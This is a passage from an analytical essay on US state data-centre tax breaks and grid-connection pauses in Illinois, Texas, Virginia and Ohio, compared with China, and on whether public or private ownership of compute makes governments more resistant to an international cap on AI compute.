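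The department estimates the value of all 34 agreements at $667 million, while CBS News cites an earlier state report that 27 data centres had received more than $983 million by 2024. The estimate is lower because officials calculate it as 6.25 percent of promised investment. The 27 data centres had promised about $8.1 billion, but at the same tax rate, $983 million in benefits would imply about $15.7 billion of spending, which is consistent with the more than $15 billion reported by Fortune (2026). Once Illinois signed an agreement, the cost to the state depended on how much the company chose to buy.

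Illinois can demand repayment from a company that misses its investment or job targets, but it has less power over one that meets them. The targets are modest, with companies promising 731 permanent jobs across the 34 sites, or about one for every $912,000 of estimated tax benefit. Companies must renew their exemption certificates every five years, which might let a later governor reopen the terms, but Pritzker's order did not use the renewals to do so.

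Talks on wider rules broke down again in the autumn. Industry and union representatives argued that a moratorium would send investment to states with weaker protections, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). The same concern makes individual states cautious about withdrawing subsidies. A national or international cap would remove much of that concern, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.

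### Texas stops connecting new sites

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting for a grid connection before approving any more. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90 percent of it for data centres (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Texas's record demand was 91 gigawatts. Many of those requests were probably speculative, since developers often apply in several places for one project.

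The pause affected permission to connect to the grid rather than a subsidy, and it had large exceptions. It did not cover approved projects already under construction, sites with their own power plants or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Like Pritzker, Abbott mostly spared companies that had already secured what they needed.

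Developers in the queue still had money at stake. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt by 24 July, ten days before the order. That came to $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would get back only 20 percent of its per-megawatt security after paying the utility's costs. If those rules applied to this deposit, the developer of a 500-megawatt site would lose at least $20 million by leaving the queue.

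On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished its review. In October two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency had been approving them by computer and had to shut down its automated filing system and ask for paper applications, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed issuing permits in November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres would affect nearby communities.

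By early December ERCOT had answers from 95 percent of the projects in the audit. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and only six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Regulators were due to discuss the full results on 17 December. Within a few months, the audit gave Texas a partial register of planned sites, covering their power, water and ownership, but foreign inspectors would still need much more than Texas plans to publish.

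### Changing the terms for existing owners

Other states have found ways to charge data centres that already have exemptions. In June 2026 Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption, which expires in 2035, but introduced a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centres use. A site with 10,000 H100s would pay about $964,000 a year. Exemption from the 5.3 percent sales tax would save its owner about $16.4 million on each set of chips, so over five years the electricity tax would recover less than a third of that saving.

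Even this partial change led the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, to accuse Virginia of "breaking its commitments", according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026). Mountain Media News disagrees, arguing that the agreements require companies to invest and hire but don't require the state to keep the exemption for any fixed period. Virginia left the exemption in place, so the question wasn't fully tested.

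Washington state's legislature voted to end the tax exemption for replacement equipment, according to the Illinois department's survey of other states. This change could matter more for AI because AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. An owner that keeps its building and its original tax break would still have to pay tax on the next set of chips.

Ohio's longest data center tax agreements limit what a new law can do. Amazon, Meta and Google have state commitments that run until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026). Governor Mike DeWine has paused new exemptions, and a state Senate bill would end them from October 2027. One sponsor has called for the state to recover past benefits, but the bill would leave existing agreements in place, according to WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another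 run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks* (2026).

In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the US Supreme Court held the federal government liable after Congress withdrew favourable accounting treatment that regulators had promised to savings banks. Congress could change the law, but the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. A company with a signed data-centre agreement might make a similar claim, depending on the agreement's wording and on state law.

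Chinese regulators reportedly went further in 2025, when they told unfinished state-funded data centres to remove foreign chips already installed. If the report is right, they changed the terms for projects already under way, whereas the American pauses of 2026 applied mainly to future projects. On this evidence, China can withdraw or change its support faster than the United States can, though Chinese local governments may quietly replace what the central government withdraws.

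### Two opposite claims about lock-in

One view is that China is more locked in because the same state plans, owns and regulates compute. MIIT sets targets for compute and would probably have to measure compliance with a cap. A city can own a failing data centre, lend to it and decide what to report about it. In the United States, a company that owns an empty data centre may have to disclose the loss to shareholders, and its lenders can force it into bankruptcy. China's state banks can more easily put off recognising such a loss.

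This argument is stronger for cities and ministries than for the central leadership. Beijing has already stopped local governments from backing small projects, and a state that owns both the businesses that gain from a cap and those that lose can use the gains to compensate for the losses.

The opposite view is that China is less locked in, because its leaders can order companies to stop and spread the losses across the state. They have also imposed losses on private investors. In July 2021 the government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits. Shares in several of the largest fell by more than half in a day, and investors had no realistic way to overturn the policy. The case shows how quickly Beijing can act against an industry it wants to shrink, but it is much weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat AI, because tutoring had little strategic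 value.

An American president has less freedom to cap compute. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. Congress could cap compute by law, but companies could then challenge the details or demand compensation. They could also spend heavily to stop the law from passing. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules.

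American elections don't reliably protect data-centre investors. In November 2026, Ohio communities approved every local measure to restrict or ban data centres (18 or 21, depending on the report). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, also wants one unless developers meet conditions on costs, labour and the environment. The local votes were directly about data centres, but other issues influenced the races for governor, and both winners will need their legislatures' support for much of what they want.

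State and local opposition could slow data center construction even if the federal government wanted more of it. But the opposition is mostly about electricity bills, water and land. A company could satisfy many opponents by paying for its own power and building on old industrial sites, while installing just as many chips. Support for a local moratorium is therefore weak evidence of support for an international cap on AI compute.

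There is better evidence for the claim that China can stop more easily if its leaders want to. The lock-in claim is about whether they would want to. A government can be slow to make a decision but quick to carry it out, so the evidence for one claim doesn't refute the other.

### Both governments kept building

Neither the US nor the Chinese government slowed AI development in 2026. Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese government had received no formal offer of a mutual cap, and it objected to American calls for restraint. The two countries made similar choices even though the Chinese state owns a far larger share of its country's compute than American governments own of theirs.

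That result counts against the claim that public ownership is necessary for a government to resist limits, because the value Trump wanted to protect from regulation belongs mostly to private investors. The result doesn't rule out an effect of public ownership in China, since state investment could lead Beijing to resist limits even if private wealth has the same effect in Washington.

Rivalry alone could also explain both decisions, because each government fears that the other will gain a military or economic advantage. If that fear is enough, an observer who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the money also influenced it.

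The effects of the differences between the United States and China are just as hard to separate. The United States leads in compute, has access to the best chips, holds competitive elections and finances most of its data centres privately. China differs on all four. If their policies diverged next year, finance would be only one of several possible explanations. Knowing only whether each government slowed down also wouldn't show whether public investment made Beijing ask for a longer transition or more compensation.

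Europe is a third case, but a poor test of whether a small public stake makes regulation easier. Its planned gigafactories are still mostly uncommitted, and EU law places extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Europe also has few frontier developers, so its rules fall largely on foreign companies. California, home to several leading developers, has a law with similar duties above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law limits how much compute a company may use.

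Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would make a more useful comparison with China on ownership, since their state funds invest heavily in AI data centres and neither country is competing to be the leading military power. Comparing them with countries of similar size that rely on private builders would better isolate the effect of ownership. But this would require each government to respond to the same proposed limit, and none has yet faced one.
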